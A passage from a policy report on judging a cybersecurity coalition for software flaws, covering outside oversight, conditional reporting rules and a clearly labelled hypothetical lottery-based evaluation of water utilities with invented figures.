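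Public reporting and seats for outside members work best together. As the 2023 White House commitments showed, outsiders often cannot verify a promise from what companies choose to publish. An outside member who can see the underlying records and publish a short dissent makes it harder to hide a year of poor performance.

Binding rules are the only item in the table that still works on a company that has stopped cooperating. The United States is preparing one for incident reporting. A 2022 law will require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious incidents to CISA, but the agency was still finalising the regulation in September 2026 (Geller, 2026, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*), and key details were still uncertain then (Poireault, 2026, *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules*). The rule would preserve some reporting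 if a voluntary channel closed. However, the reports would go to the same weakened agency, and they would not protect anyone if they went unread.

Legislators could also write a rule that takes effect only when cooperation fails. For instance, reporting could become compulsory if members miss more than 20% of their reporting deadlines in two consecutive quarters, and remain so until they have met the target for a year. Such a rule would give companies a reason to keep the voluntary scheme working. Someone other than the members would have to count the missed deadlines.

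### Judging results

Both safeguards and penalties depend on knowing whether the coalition works. Katie Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that Gold Eagle should "establish a baseline now", or nobody would ever know if it had helped. Founders should measure a baseline before the coalition starts, because members will find it hard to reconstruct last year's repair times from memory.

The most useful measure for work on software flaws is the time from the first report to the installed fix. A published patch does not protect a hospital that has not installed it, so Anthropic's figures for Project Glasswing cannot show how much safer users became. Flaws that remain open must count too, because a coalition that averages only finished repairs will look faster if it ignores its oldest problems. It can avoid this by including every flaw still open at the end of the year in the average, at its current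 age.

The equivalent measure for warnings is the share that recipients act on. A search that finds nothing counts as action because the recipient has ruled out an attack. The coalition also needs to report separately what share of all weak operators in the area it covers. If it counts only its members, it can report 100% coverage while missing nearly all the operators that need help.

Lastly, the coalition has to estimate what would have happened without it. In a year of alarming news about AI, many organisations will patch faster even if they don't join. Comparing members with non-members is a weak test, because organisations that join often already take security seriously. If a coalition has more applicants than places, it can choose its first members by lottery and compare them with the applicants that have to wait.

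Bluewater, a hypothetical coalition with invented numbers, helps water utilities fix security flaws. It receives 240 applications for 120 places, so it holds separate lotteries for large and small utilities. The lotteries produce two groups of 120, each with 90 large utilities and 30 small ones. All 240 utilities get urgent warnings, but only the group that wins places gets Bluewater's engineers and AI tools in the first year.

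| | Members, before | Members, after a year | Waiting group, before | Waiting group, after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average days from report to installed fix | 55 | 35 | 55 | 47 |
| Large utilities only | 40 | 16 | 40 | 30 |
| Small utilities only | 100 | 92 | 100 | 98 |
| Share of warnings acted on | 30% | 65% | 30% | 45% |

Members' repair times fell by 20 days, but the waiting group's fell by 8 days without Bluewater's help, so 12 days is a better estimate of Bluewater's effect than the 20 it could announce. Likewise, the share of warnings acted on rose by 35 percentage points among members and 15 points in the waiting group, so Bluewater's estimated effect is 20 points.

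Small utilities also saved less time than the average. Compared with the waiting group, Bluewater saved large utilities 14 days and small ones only 6. With 30 small utilities in each group, a 6-day saving could easily be chance. And if the state has 300 small utilities, Bluewater's 30 small members are only 10% of them.

These estimates may be slightly too low, because a supplier that fixes its product for Bluewater's members will probably send the fix to the waiting group too. Bluewater has good reason to continue, but a poor case for spending its second year in the same way. It should move engineers from the large utilities, which now install fixes in 16 days, to the small ones, which still need three months. It should also set a target before the year begins, such as 60 days for small utilities and 25% coverage, and agree to close or redesign the programme for small utilities if it misses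 both.
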